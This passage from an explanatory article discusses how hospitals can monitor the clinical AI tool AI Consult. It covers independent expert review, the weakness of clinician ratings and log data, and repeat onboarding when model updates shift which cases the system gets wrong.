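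The choice of reviewers also affects what a local test finds. Penda's own quality team checked 100 visits with the first version of AI Consult and found no harmful advice in the 99 it could assess. The outside panel later judged 7.8% of the responses it reviewed potentially harmful. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 99 would be less than one in 1,000. The panel reviewed a different period and only the longest type of response, and it counted minor concerns as well as major ones. Even so, a hospital would be wise to include some reviewers who did not choose or build the tool.

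### Monitoring and repeat onboarding

Clinicians' own ratings are a poor way to monitor an AI system, because clinicians cannot give a bad rating to an error they have not noticed. Obong'o and colleagues report that 99.5% of clinicians' ratings of the first version of AI Consult were positive. The rating period included the three months in which the panel found the harmful advice, though some of that advice was probably a matter of opinion.

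Software logs are better for some purposes, such as showing that use is falling, that one clinic ignores most alerts, or that red alerts have suddenly become more frequent. To measure appropriate reliance, however, somebody has to decide whether the advice was right. A hospital could ask experts to review a random sample every few months, including green results. It could then tell each department what share of correct advice its clinicians followed and what share of wrong advice they rejected. Managers who see only the first figure will tend to push for more agreement with the AI.

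Clinicians can learn about their own performance from the same review. Sarah Kiptinness of Penda told TIME that the company wanted to give more individual feedback, such as telling a clinician that she manages obstetric cases very well but should study certain areas of paediatrics. Such feedback would also help her decide when to rely on the AI, by showing her where her own judgement is weaker. It would need to be based on enough cases, since a clinician who sees ten children in a month can look weak by chance.

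Updates are a good reason to repeat onboarding, because old warnings may no longer apply. AI Consult can switch to another language model without a redesign, which makes it easy to improve but also easy to change without clinicians noticing. Agweyu and colleagues describe their trial results as a benchmark for one point in time, because performance depends on the model version. For the same reason, they recommend continued monitoring in their safety study, similar to the checks regulators make on medicines after approval.

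Clinicians can still need new onboarding after an update that improves an AI system's average accuracy. Suppose a hospital keeps 200 practice cases with known answers, and the old version of the system gets 20 of them wrong. An update corrects 13 of these errors but introduces five new ones. Accuracy rises from 90% to 94%, yet clinicians now face five errors on cases where they have learned from experience to trust the AI. They may also keep rejecting its advice on cases like the 13 it now gets right.

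The hospital could find these 18 changes by running the same 200 cases through both versions before the switch. If the changes followed a pattern, such as new errors on X-rays of children, clinicians could practise on a few of those cases in ten minutes instead of repeating the whole course. The hospital would have to add new cases regularly, because a fixed set cannot reveal errors on kinds of patients it leaves out. Obong'o and colleagues also recommend continuing training and technical support after launch, although they based this on interviews and patterns of use and did not compare continuing support with a single course.
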